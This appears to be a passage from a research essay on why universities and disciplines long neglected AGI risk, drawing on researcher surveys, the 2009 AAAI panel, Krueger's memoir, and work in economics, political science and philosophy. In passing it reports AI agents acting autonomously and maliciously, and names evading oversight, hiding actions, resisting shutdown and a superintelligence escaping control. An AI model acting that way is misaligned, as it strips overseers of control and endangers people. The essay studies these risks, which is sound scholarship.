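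The evidence for stigma is mostly testimony from senior people, and nobody has counted the grants or jobs that researchers lost by talking about human-level AI. The roboticist Brooks (2018) disagrees with Nilsson's diagnosis. He thinks human-level intelligence attracted most researchers to the field for its first sixty years, and that they failed to reach it because it is very hard. Others rejected the goal on principle. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford argued that AI need not copy people any more than aeroplanes copy birds, and that there is no shortage of human minds. Many researchers had also stopped expecting success soon. At a Dartmouth anniversary conference in 2006, 81% of the 123 people who voted said that machines able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence were more than fifty years away or would never exist. Michie's poll used a less strict standard, so the two results aren't directly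 comparable, but so many people were probably not just protecting their reputations.

Meanwhile a separate community had formed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no university post, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to build safe advanced AI and later to study its dangers. Ben Goertzel chaired another institute that organised workshops and conferences on AGI, a name that set the work apart from mainstream AI. Some members were academics, and the two groups read each other's work. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by Yudkowsky's institute under its new name, MIRI, includes the employment test among its possible definitions and ranks it as harder than earning a university degree. But the contact was limited. Nilsson's history dates the Singularity Institute to 2004, and a forum post, *Nils Nilsson's AI History*, points out that the book mentions the institute's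 concern with "risk" without explaining what the risk is.

By 2012, the existing terms for general AI had become a problem. Müller and Bostrom coined a new one for their survey of AI experts. They avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because these would link the questionnaire to particular groups, and "human-level intelligence" because the notion "generates resistance".

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

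The main professional society for AI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), examined the subject once in this period. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, set up a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and David Waltz. Waltz had published one of the three forecasts Muehlhauser found. No panel member came from the Singularity Institute or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

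AAAI asked the panel to consider machines that match or surpass people, Good's intelligence explosion, the possible loss of human control, and whether researchers needed guidelines. After months of discussion by email and phone, members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The chairs liked the symbolism but thought the situations were very different. The biologists had faced sudden advances, while AI researchers openly called their progress somewhat disappointing.

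*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported overall scepticism among panel members about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. The group that considered these questions suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to shorter-term problems. Other members discussed privacy, criminal uses of AI, legal liability and machines that fake emotion. But the panel also wanted more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" to help researchers study how likely one was.

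The report gives no probabilities and doesn't explain the panel's confidence, although it recommends sharing the reasons for it with the public. It was an interim report, and AAAI's page on the panel has no final one. The panel is therefore good evidence of what leading researchers believed in 2009, but it provides little support for those beliefs.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk given about five years later, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and that the warnings, which came from outside AI, had seemed alarmist. He said that by then a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. This fits the disbelief explanation better than the incentive explanation. The panel's members were leading researchers who had little to fear from hiring committees, and Selman credited the change to technical progress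 without mentioning new grants or journals for work on risk. Stigma still mattered, though, if the warnings were easier to dismiss because they came from outside AI.

### Did narrow research lead to general systems?

Researchers who set general intelligence aside can argue that their narrow work eventually made general systems possible. For DARPA's speech programme, the doctoral student James Baker built a system to recognise spoken chess moves, and most speech recognisers were still using versions of his techniques decades later. From 2012, neural networks succeeded at image recognition, then at Atari games and Go. Language models learned one narrow task, predicting the next word, and the larger ones turned out to be surprisingly general. No system from the AGI conferences had a comparable effect.

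This is a strong argument for measurable tasks, but a weaker one for how the field chose its methods. Funding for neural networks had dwindled to almost nothing after Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about simple versions of them in 1969. Selman says that the core ideas behind deep learning date from the mid-1980s but needed far more computing power and data, and that many researchers had moved on before these arrived. Companies such as OpenAI also revived the explicit goal of AGI before general systems existed. Nilsson predicted in 1995 that programs of general competence would use specialised programs as tools, much as people do, and this has held up well. He never thought that the field had to choose between general and specialised programs.

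Progress on benchmarks is a much weaker excuse for neglecting the danger, because a few researchers could have worked on Wiener's problem while others built speech recognisers. A better excuse is that nobody knew what kind of machine to study. In the 2000s, theorists often assumed a machine that chooses whatever action maximises its expected utility. Burden and colleagues doubt that a generally intelligent system has to work that way, so some of the earlier theory might not have applied to the systems that were eventually built. But Wiener's question about whether we have given a machine the right purpose doesn't depend on the machine's design, and researchers could have worked on it at any time after 1960.

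## Whether disbelief in AGI explains the lack of research

The most serious alternative to the incentive explanation is that most academics had considered AGI and concluded that it was impossible, centuries away or harmless. They would then have had a good reason not to work on Wiener's question, and changing the rules for grants and tenure would have made little difference. This explanation is easier to test than claims about stigma, because several groups have surveyed AI researchers' beliefs since 2012.

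### What AI researchers believed

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people by what year there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They wrote to attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. They received 170 replies (31%). The median answer was 2040, or 2050 among the most-cited authors, and only seven people said never.

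The respondents then had to assume that such a machine would exist and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average they gave 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". People from the AGI conferences, who made up over 40% of the sample, raised this figure by giving an average of 24%. The most-cited authors gave 8% and the Greek researchers 6%. These lower figures are more informative, since Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences and assumed that most people in the other two groups had never heard of them. Even so, an average of 8% is much too high to count as disbelief.

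About 30 respondents ticked a box saying that no method would ever contribute to building such a machine, yet most of them must also have named a year by which they thought it had a 50% chance of existing.

In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran a much larger survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. It received 2,778 responses, from about 15% of those it contacted. Half of those who answered one question gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Still, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

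The same survey shows how unstable such answers are. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. It gave the same chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that few respondents had worked out a forecast before they were asked.

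For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. They asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", instead of asking for probabilities. The team's own summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, gives the answer as "Our survey suggests not". In the same survey, 54% said AI has more benefits than risks and 9% said the reverse (Tech Brew, 2025).

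This is consistent with the AI Impacts survey. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked for a number and still name misinformation when asked what worries her most, since misinformation is already happening. The open-ended question measures what people have on their minds. Together, the two surveys suggest that many AI researchers thought a catastrophe was possible but seldom thought about it.

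### Did the sceptics know the arguments?

Field (2025) investigated the reasons for such views in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied, two-thirds of them academics. The survey set a demanding standard for AGI, defining it as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", only 27% agreed that existing kinds of machine learning can produce it, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks.

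This much disbelief is the best survey evidence for the rival explanation. But 77% also agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% of them thought both that AGI was too far away to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't involve AGI. Agreeing that researchers in general should be concerned also didn't commit them to doing anything themselves.

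Field's most quoted finding is that the least concerned respondents knew the least about safety concepts. One such concept is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. The survey found that 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or better.) Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

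The data only weakly support this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Ten respondents were safety researchers, most of whom Field had recruited through a safety fellowship, and a few people who know the vocabulary and worry a great deal could produce much of a correlation that small. People who are already worried also tend to read about the risks, which could produce the same correlation. Field tested whether reading changes opinions by giving each respondent one of four short readings at random. Opinions barely changed, whether the reading was a warning about AGI or an ordinary news story, but five minutes of reading is a weak test.

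However, a correlation in the appendix shows that respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, an advanced topic in machine learning, were more likely to say that AGI was too far away to worry about. So these sceptics weren't generally ignorant. They knew more about how the systems of the time worked, which in 2024 was a respectable basis for doubting that such systems would soon outdo the best scientists.

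Many other researchers shared that doubt. AAAI, the society whose 2009 panel had been sceptical, surveyed 475 people in 2025. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

Surveys from 2026 found more alarm, but they measured different things. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. The panel included policy advisers as well as AI researchers, and its definition of a catastrophe included losses of more than $100 billion, which a bad cyberattack might cause without threatening anyone's survival. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or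 stopping frontier AI development. Opinion may have shifted less than these results suggest, since 49% had already answered "eventually, but not soon" or "never" when Field asked when we should build AGI. People can also want a slowdown because they are worried about jobs or misinformation.

### Why people who saw a risk worked on something else

In 2023, half of the respondents to AI Impacts' survey put the chance of extinction or something like it at 5% or more. That year, safety papers made up 1.5% of the papers at ten leading conferences, by Silva and Oduro's count. Disbelief can't easily explain why a field in which so many people saw a risk of that size did so little research on it. Michie's poll showed much the same thing in 1972.

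People who answer surveys about AGI may be more worried about it than people who don't. Hubert Dreyfus, who had compared AI to alchemy in 1965, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey because he thought the questionnaire was biased and any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. To check whether non-respondents were more sceptical, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them to reply and got three more answers. These gave no sign of greater scepticism, but three answers are too few to settle the question.

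Selective response can't fully explain the puzzle, however. Even if everyone who ignored the AI Impacts survey put the risk at zero, about 7% of the people contacted would still have put it at 5% or more. That 7% is several times safety's share of papers. This is a rough comparison of people with papers, and not everyone who sees a risk should drop other work. But the true share who saw that much risk was presumably higher than 7%, since some people who ignored the survey were busy rather than sceptical.

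A better answer is that the probabilities didn't mean much to the people who gave them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the complaint that people who offer odds on extinction are "just giving you their gut feeling". The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that the AI Impacts questions had a loaded framing, and one participant regretted having taken part. Someone who writes 5% because they have to give a number may behave like someone who believes the answer is zero. If so, the surveys overstate how many researchers held a belief they might have acted on.

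Others may have wanted the work done, but by somebody else. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that 69% of respondents to AI Impacts' 2022 survey thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it did, up from 49% in 2016. The median respondent gave about an even chance that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Any one researcher could reasonably leave the subject to others, because a specialist in computer vision might be of little use on the off-switch problem, and science depends on people sticking to what they do well. But that doesn't explain why so few others worked on it. According to the incentive explanation, people approve of the research but don't do it because nobody will reward them for it. A survey could separate these motives only by asking people why they chose their topics.

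Lack of a tractable question was long a good reason for researchers to stay away, but it became a weaker one in 2015. That year the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published a list of research priorities with an open letter. The list included how to design systems that don't resist being switched off or repurposed, and described both theoretical and practical work on this as apparently tractable. Even so, researchers were still publishing very few papers on the theory of goal-seeking agents in 2020. The list may have persuaded people that the questions existed without persuading them that they could make progress, because a doctoral student can know that a problem is open and still have no way to solve it before her funding runs out.

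### From mockery to the extinction statement, 2013–2023

David Krueger joined the deep learning group at the University of Montreal as a master's student in 2013, having entered AI largely because he feared human extinction. According to his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, he expected that the experts either had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to machines replacing humanity, or "hadn't really thought about it". With a few exceptions, they hadn't. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI arrived, Krueger replied that it would eat the earth, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

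Krueger is not a neutral witness. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger considers extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course, and some of the conversations he recalls took place more than a decade ago. His account fits the surveys, but it doesn't fit either explanation neatly, because people who have never considered a question have neither rejected it nor avoided it out of fear for their careers. Incentives may still have mattered indirectly, by giving them strong reasons to think about other things.

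Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the subject harder to ignore in 2014. According to *Diary of a Doomer*, virtually all AI researchers were annoyed by the press coverage, which they saw as ignorant speculation. They reportedly engaged with the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and then one of Krueger's supervisors, attributed the concerns to people reading too much science fiction. He played them down on Radio Canada and sent the interview to the group's mailing list with an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's letter. Krueger objected, and the thread grew to 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

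The argument Krueger remembers best from those weeks is Bengio's point that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent. This is a weak objection, since nobody was arguing that physical size would make AI dangerous. But people tend to remember their opponents' worst arguments, so it may not have been Bengio's best. Bengio also wrote Krueger, then a student, eleven emails about the topic, so he was at least taking him seriously.

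Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, began speaking publicly about the risk in 2013, which should have made it harder to dismiss the concern as coming from outsiders. Many deep learning researchers dismissed him anyway, as a representative of older approaches to AI that their own methods were replacing. Andrew Ng, who had sat on AAAI's panel in 2008–09, compared worrying about the risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. By about 2016 the mockery had given way to polite indifference. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would reply that this was cool and describe their own work on computer vision.

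The most prominent changes of mind came in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, whose students had helped to start the deep learning boom, left Google in May over fears about the future of AI (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). At the end of that month, he, Bengio and hundreds of others signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also signed (Michigan Public, 2023). Krueger says he initiated the statement. In a New York Times article that the Oman Observer republished, Bengio said that existing systems were nowhere near posing an existential risk, but that there was too much uncertainty about systems one, two or five years away.

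Bengio's case is strong evidence for the disbelief explanation. He was a tenured professor with an international reputation in both 2014 and 2023, so no hiring committee or grant panel could have done much to him in either year, but AI had changed in between. Hinton's case is a little less clear. He had worked at Google since 2013 and spoke out as he left, which suggests that his employer's interests affected when he spoke, though not necessarily what he believed. Both men had also spent decades on a method that most of their field considered hopeless. In 2014 it had just begun to work, and they can't have been eager to hear that this was bad news. That was an incentive too, but reforming journals or tenure wouldn't have removed it.

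### The case against studying AGI risk

Some academics considered the subject carefully and still decided that it didn't deserve their time. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that people who talk about AGI don't share a goal, which makes claims about progress hard to test, and that the promise of generality lets developers put off deciding what a system is for. This is a good argument against organising a field around building AGI, but a weaker one against studying the risk. If companies are spending vast sums in pursuit of something they can't define, outsiders have more reason to ask what they might build. Researchers can also describe the danger in terms of specific abilities, without using the word AGI. Axios lists long-term planning, hiding actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown, each of which can be tested separately.

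A related complaint is that predictions about AGI are closer to philosophy, or even religion, than to science. Fisher and Severini trace these predictions to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from coal production and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. They place the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the same tradition. He forecasts a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s and calls it our destiny. Academics who learned about AGI through Kurzweil had reason to be wary. But Fisher and Severini distinguish his claim of inevitability from a weaker claim, which they attribute to Bostrom, that such a transformation is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. The weaker claim is enough to justify some research, just as people study large asteroids without believing that one is destined to hit us.

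Fisher and Severini also argue that sceptics rely on non-technical assumptions of their own, for example about how far ahead it makes sense to predict. They cite Hinton's remark that optimists and pessimists differ more in mood than on technical matters, and that he is "mildly depressed". If Hinton is right, AI researchers' knowledge of how neural networks work gave them less authority to dismiss the subject than they supposed.

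Many critics object that worrying about extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Scientific American names discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Carlini replies in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that extinction scenarios lie on the same spectrum as these harms and mostly take them one step further, with more capable models. This is more convincing for some harms than for others. A model that ruthlessly pursues a badly chosen objective is a small version of the extinction story, but a biased hiring tool isn't obviously one. Ethics papers kept their share of papers at the ten conferences while safety papers multiplied, which is evidence against a distraction within research. The conference figures don't show whether journalists and ministers were distracted, which is what many of the critics care about.

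Other sceptics accept that AGI may come but don't expect it to be dangerous. In Field's survey, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. In their Noema essay, Blake Richards and colleagues argue that AI depends on people for energy, materials and hardware maintenance, so it would have little to gain from destroying them. That holds for today's AI, but the argument weakens as machines take over more of the supply chain, and it doesn't rule out a loss of control that leaves people alive.

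The evidence from 2026 on this dispute is mixed. Axios reports that the *International AI Safety Report* judged existing systems unable to cause humanity to lose control, but also that AI agents have acted autonomously and maliciously in some recent cases. These agents didn't behave like tools that do only what their users want. Nobody has tested whether people could still contain much more capable agents, so the sceptics may yet be right about extinction.

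The sceptics have mostly lost the argument about timing. One of Field's respondents wrote that language models lacked the reasoning abilities needed to synthesise new knowledge, and this is now false. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) writes that AI designing better AI, which in turn designs better AI, was an "abstract, futuristic" idea until recently. He now considers it plausible because of what frontier systems can do in programming, mathematics and research, and how long they can work coherently. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, with a real risk that capabilities will outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories' employers benefit from seeming close to a breakthrough, but Conitzer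 does not rely on the signatories' word. The 76% in AAAI's survey could still be right that scaling alone won't produce AGI, since developers have done more than enlarge their models, but doubts about that method no longer give anyone a reason to ignore the subject.

The earlier doubts could still be reasonable. Someone who ignored AGI in 1990 because they thought it wouldn't arrive within thirty years was right. But researchers who planned to wait until the danger was closer needed to leave enough time to do the research. In 2019, Hanson still argued that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk. A student who started a doctorate that autumn, finished in five years and immediately became an assistant professor would not yet have come up for tenure.

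## How disciplines decide which questions belong to them

Academics outside AI research could also have studied AGI. Economists study what happens to wages when machines replace workers, political scientists study arms races, and philosophers have long argued about how a rational agent would behave. None of them needed a large computer to start. Yet most of them did not study AGI until the 2020s, and one proposed reason is how universities divide questions among disciplines.

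### What a question loses by having no discipline

The modern disciplines took shape in the decades around 1900. American scholars founded the American Economic Association in 1885, the American Philosophical Association in 1900 and the American Political Science Association in 1903. Over the twentieth century, associations like these came to run journals and the annual meetings where departments interviewed job candidates, and a doctorate in the discipline became the normal requirement for a post. Economics departments now hire each other's graduates, who later referee papers for economics journals. A department that trains its students in something no other department hires for therefore risks leaving them without academic jobs.

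A question that belongs to no discipline therefore has few doctoral students, and so later has few specialists to referee papers or supervise the next generation. This can last for decades but isn't permanent. American universities had no computer science departments before the 1960s, and most created one fairly quickly once companies and governments wanted the graduates.

Hanson uses his picture of crowded cities and empty countryside to explain why academics rarely fill such gaps. In *Academia's Abstraction Failure*, he argues that most of them can justify their research only by comparing it with nearby research that might cite them. A few scholars have enough prestige to get a hearing for something they found outside their field, and may even broaden the field, but they usually have more rewarding things to do. When journalists or managers find something important, people ask why the nearest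 academics hadn't mentioned it and treat that silence as a reason for doubt.

Hanson offers little data for any of this beyond the Twitter poll behind his 2% figure. His claim that a topic's importance is only weakly related to the number of academics near it would also need a measure of importance that people accept. A reader asked why researchers, rather than funders, should be responsible for cost-effectiveness. Hanson would presumably answer that funders don't check it either, since he thinks they mainly buy prestige by associating with academics, who decide among themselves who is prestigious.

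The best defence of disciplines is that they catch mistakes. A labour economist will quickly notice if a paper on automation has ignored what displaced workers do next, but nobody has equivalent training in AGI as a whole. Most outsiders who claim to have found something the specialists missed are wrong, so the specialists' silence is a reason for doubt unless they never examined the question.

Even some people frustrated by their disciplines accept this defence. The economist Jakub Growiec, who calls himself a "doomer", finds it very hard to publish on transformative AI, economists' usual term for AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. But he still prefers peer review to posting papers unreviewed or publishing in edited books whose authors often choose their own reviewers. He wants a new journal for the subject, with the same indexing and impact factor as other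 mainstream journals.

### Economics

Economists have written a lot about AI. Eamon Duede and colleagues found that the share of economics papers that study or use AI rose tenfold in five years to 5%, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI-engaged economics papers are growing rapidly* (2025). That share would include a paper on farm prices that only used machine learning to sort its data. *Mapping the Landscape of the Economics of AI Literature* grouped more than 4,600 papers by topic and found that they concentrated on supply chains, labour markets and language models. In *Mapping the AI literature*, Poquiz and Hampton (2025) found that uses of AI in human resources made up the largest share of published studies. There doesn't seem to be a published count of papers on AGI in the leading economics journals.

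The best available sample comes from a conference that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of leading American economists, held at Stanford in September 2025. In their introduction to the resulting volume, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the organisers Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write that they asked participants to "suspend disbelief" and assume that something like what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" already existed. Each participant then worked out what this would mean for their own area.

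One of the sixteen studies in the volume is mainly about existential risk. The others cover familiar economic subjects such as innovation, competition, the organisation of firms, jobs and taxes, though some reach conclusions that are far from ordinary. In Restrepo's chapter, wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to reproduce a worker's abilities, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. Ben Jones argues that physical experiments, regulators and slow adoption would hold back innovation even if intelligence were unlimited. Economists could therefore write about AGI with their existing tools, but these sixteen groups did so because the organisers had asked them to.

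A much better-known forecast, Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), leaves AGI out. It treats the economy as a collection of tasks and uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which puts the GDP gain at roughly the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI cut the cost of 5% of tasks by 15%, for example, GDP would rise by about 0.75%. Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, took his figures from existing estimates of which tasks are exposed to AI and how much it helps with them. The forum critique *Contra Acemoglu on AI* gives his result as an increase of about 0.06% in annual productivity growth.

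This is a reasonable way to forecast the effects of tools like today's. But if the exposure and savings figures describe present systems, they can't describe AGI, which by definition could do most tasks. The theorem is also an approximation for small changes. If AGI cut the cost of every task by 90%, the economy could produce about ten times as much from the same resources, yet the simple multiplication would give a gain of only 90%. A one-off saving on today's tasks also doesn't capture machines that speed up research and so raise growth for years.

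The inputs are in dispute even for present AI. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how exposed jobs are to AI and found that they differ most for the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketers and tax preparers.

Economists have good terms for this problem but seldom apply them to AGI. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) discusses the common assumption that people who didn't answer a survey resemble those who did. Collecting more answers in the same way can't show whether the assumption is true. A forecast calibrated on past data depends on a similar assumption, that the future will resemble the past. This is a strong assumption, though the forecast looks cautious because it involves no speculation about new machines.

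Dominitz and Manski don't draw this parallel, and they are sceptical about superintelligence. They see no sign that the dominant kind of machine learning will outperform people at missing-data problems, which can be solved only with a different type of data or a further assumption. They may be right, but this is weak evidence against AGI, because a machine could fail at problems that people can't solve either and still do most work better than people do.

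In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the NBER volume's chapter on existential risk, Charles Jones (2025) of Stanford admits that the question at first seemed "too open-ended" for standard economics. He found a way to approach it in Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules, so by their standard, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

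In his model, a representative person divides income between consumption and spending that lowers a one-time risk of extinction. The best division is the point at which moving one more dollar to safety would gain as much in expected future life as it would lose in present consumption. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, this works out as:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

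Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01. He sets the risk at 1%. The value of a remaining life is about 180 times a year's consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). Multiplying the three gives 1.8%, so it could be worth spending at least that share of GDP on safety, even without counting future generations. His full model gives 15.8% under its baseline assumptions and an average above 8% when he varies them at random.

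Effectiveness is the least certain of these numbers. The baseline assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Nobody has data on either assumption, and in some scenarios, where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount to spend is nothing. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to a budget, but the paper shows that an economist can study extinction with a textbook method. In 2024 Jones had used a related model to ask what one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth accepting for growth of 10% a year. He found that the acceptable risk could be quite large if AI also reduced mortality, so the method doesn't always favour caution.

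Few economists followed this route, partly because their discipline had changed. Galofré-Vilà found that theory's share of articles in the five most prestigious economics journals fell between 2000 and 2024, while empirical fields such as labour and development grew. Empirical economists can't measure the effects of a technology that doesn't exist yet. Growiec also blames theorists' habit of dividing production between capital and labour, with AI as a kind of capital that people use. He prefers to separate physical work from information processing, whether people or machines do them, but says reviewers hate unfamiliar setups.

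The leading journals weren't completely closed to the subject. In 2021 one of the American Economic Association's journals published William Nordhaus's article on whether an "economic singularity" was approaching. Nordhaus had won a Nobel prize three years earlier, so Hanson would expect this too.

Some economists had never asked what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, writes that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking this. He had read other people making the argument but hadn't absorbed it. This resembles what Krueger found among deep learning researchers in 2013, except that Cunningham specialised in the effect of AI.

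The Economist's *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* (June 2026) still called most academic economists "oddly uninterested" in the impact of AI. A month later, more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did. Acemoglu signed it, although he had told Fortune that much of the talk about AI and productivity was "brainless". The signatories are a small part of the profession, and signing a statement takes much less work than writing a paper. The risk they name is large-scale job displacement, and their three short points don't mention extinction.

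### Political science

Political scientists came to AGI later, if the study of international relations is typical. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that scholars of international relations have focused "overwhelmingly" on narrow AI. Researchers have a reason to say that others neglected their subject, but the paper's footnotes support the claim. For the idea that the first to reach superintelligence could take over the world, they cite five works: Bostrom's book, a blog, two chapters in one edited volume and an article in *Isonomia Quarterly*. None is from a leading international relations journal. Five citations are a tiny sample, but no broader count seems to exist.

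The paper also suggests why international relations scholars had trouble seeing part of the subject. Two of the three risks it describes, being overtaken by a rival and stumbling into war, are familiar from earlier arms races. The third is that people lose control of the machines. International relations scholars usually describe a world of competing states with no authority above them. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with superintelligence could take control of the others, and that a superintelligence that escaped control could take control of everyone. The usual theories allow for a state taking control, but not for a superintelligence doing so.

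The American Political Science Association's task force on AI produced the report *Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science* (2026). The abstract of its *Introduction* lists the report's subjects as democracy, public administration, national security, international relations, the labour market, public opinion, the information ecosystem, and research and teaching. AGI isn't on the list, although an epilogue discusses the rapid arrival of AI agents. The list closely follows the existing subfields of political science, as one would expect if each specialist wrote about how AI affects their own subject.

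Disciplines' preferred methods may also have kept them from studying AGI. Torreblanca, Dinneen and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 91,632 articles published in 156 political science journals between 2003 and 2023. Studies designed to isolate a cause, for example by comparing groups that differ only by chance, became more common and attracted extra citations, while approaches that rely on strong modelling assumptions declined. The change was concentrated in top journals and among authors at highly ranked universities, and most of it came from survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen respondents different information or questions. A survey experiment can show how a warning about AGI affects voters, but not whether two governments would race to build it.

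Game theory can at least clarify that question. In a 2026 working paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them teach, each firm spends a smaller share on safety as more firms enter the race. Firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

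Their model also implies, less obviously, that restricting computing power can make matters worse when there are only a few competitors, because firms with more resources may spend some of them on safety. It also implies that a firm that credibly commits to going slowly can lead its rivals to slow down. These results depend on assuming that being first is enormously valuable and that speed competes with safety for the same resources. Both assumptions seem plausible, but no one has measured how strong either effect is. The paper came out through NBER, where its first readers were more likely to be economists than political scientists.

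### Philosophy

*Philosophical Studies*, a leading philosophy journal, published 22 articles in its seventh issue of 2025, according to the Dutch national library's Digitale Bibliotheek. Judging by the titles, 21 of them are about AI safety or alignment, and the other is about bias in machine learning. Three deal with the off-switch problem, on which the big AI conferences accepted very few papers that year.

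This was evidently a themed issue, so it isn't evidence of AI's usual share of the journal. It does show that a leading journal could find enough philosophers to write on the subject and enough referees to review their papers. The issue also included opponents. David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* disputes the idea of an intelligence explosion, and Rendall and colleagues call it possibly one of the two strongest pieces on that side. A new journal, *Philosophy of AI*, has since appeared. Löhr's *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of "Philosophy of AI"* introduces its first article, *AI Survival Stories*, which classifies the ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or governments might ban the research. Powerful AI might have goals that give it no reason to destroy us, or we might reliably detect and disable the systems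 that do have a reason.

Philosophers can write papers like this because their discipline accepts arguments about things that don't exist. An economist who assumes a superintelligent machine has to defend the assumption, whereas a philosopher can usually ask what would follow if there were one. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain, also suits the off-switch problem well. Elliott Thornley's article in the 2025 issue calls the problem "an AI engineering puzzle for decision theorists", so an editor can see which specialists could referee the article. But this method involves few checks against the world, so a proof about an ideal agent may be correct and still have little to do with systems that companies train on text.

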